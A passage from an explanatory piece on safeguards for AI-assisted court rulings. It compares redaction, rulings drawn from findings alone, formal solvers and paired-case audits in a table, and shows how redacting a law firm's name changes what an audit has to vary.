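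The record should also include the original ruling, opinion and reasoning trace, since a rerun may not reproduce them. An openly downloadable model is easier to preserve because the court can store its own copy.

### What each would offer the tenant

| Design | What the losing tenant gains | What could still defeat her unfairly | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redaction | The firm's name can't count against her | Proxies for the firm | Human prosecutors in California use it; tests of it on AI rulings would be a further step |
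| Ruling from findings alone | If she overturns a decisive finding, the ruling must change | Findings chosen to reach a result | Tested on grading, fact-checking and similar tasks; a proposal for courts |
| Solver | She can check every step from the formulas to the result | A bad translation, or a disputed assumption | Tested on contract clauses and statutes, not whole cases |
| Paired-case audit | Evidence of a hidden influence, and perhaps a new ruling | Cues nobody tested, or effects too small to detect | Researchers have run paired tests on AI sentencing; the deployment and appeal procedure above is a proposal |

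The designs work better together, though combining them changes what the audit must test. Once a court deletes the firm's name, a test that swaps only the name will always pass, because the name can no longer affect the ruling. The auditor would have to vary what remains, for instance by presenting the same arguments in the famous firm's style and in a plainer one. If the landlord still won more often with the famous firm's style, the auditor could compare the findings in the two versions to find where they first differ. In the boiler dispute, that might be the finding that a text message isn't written notice.
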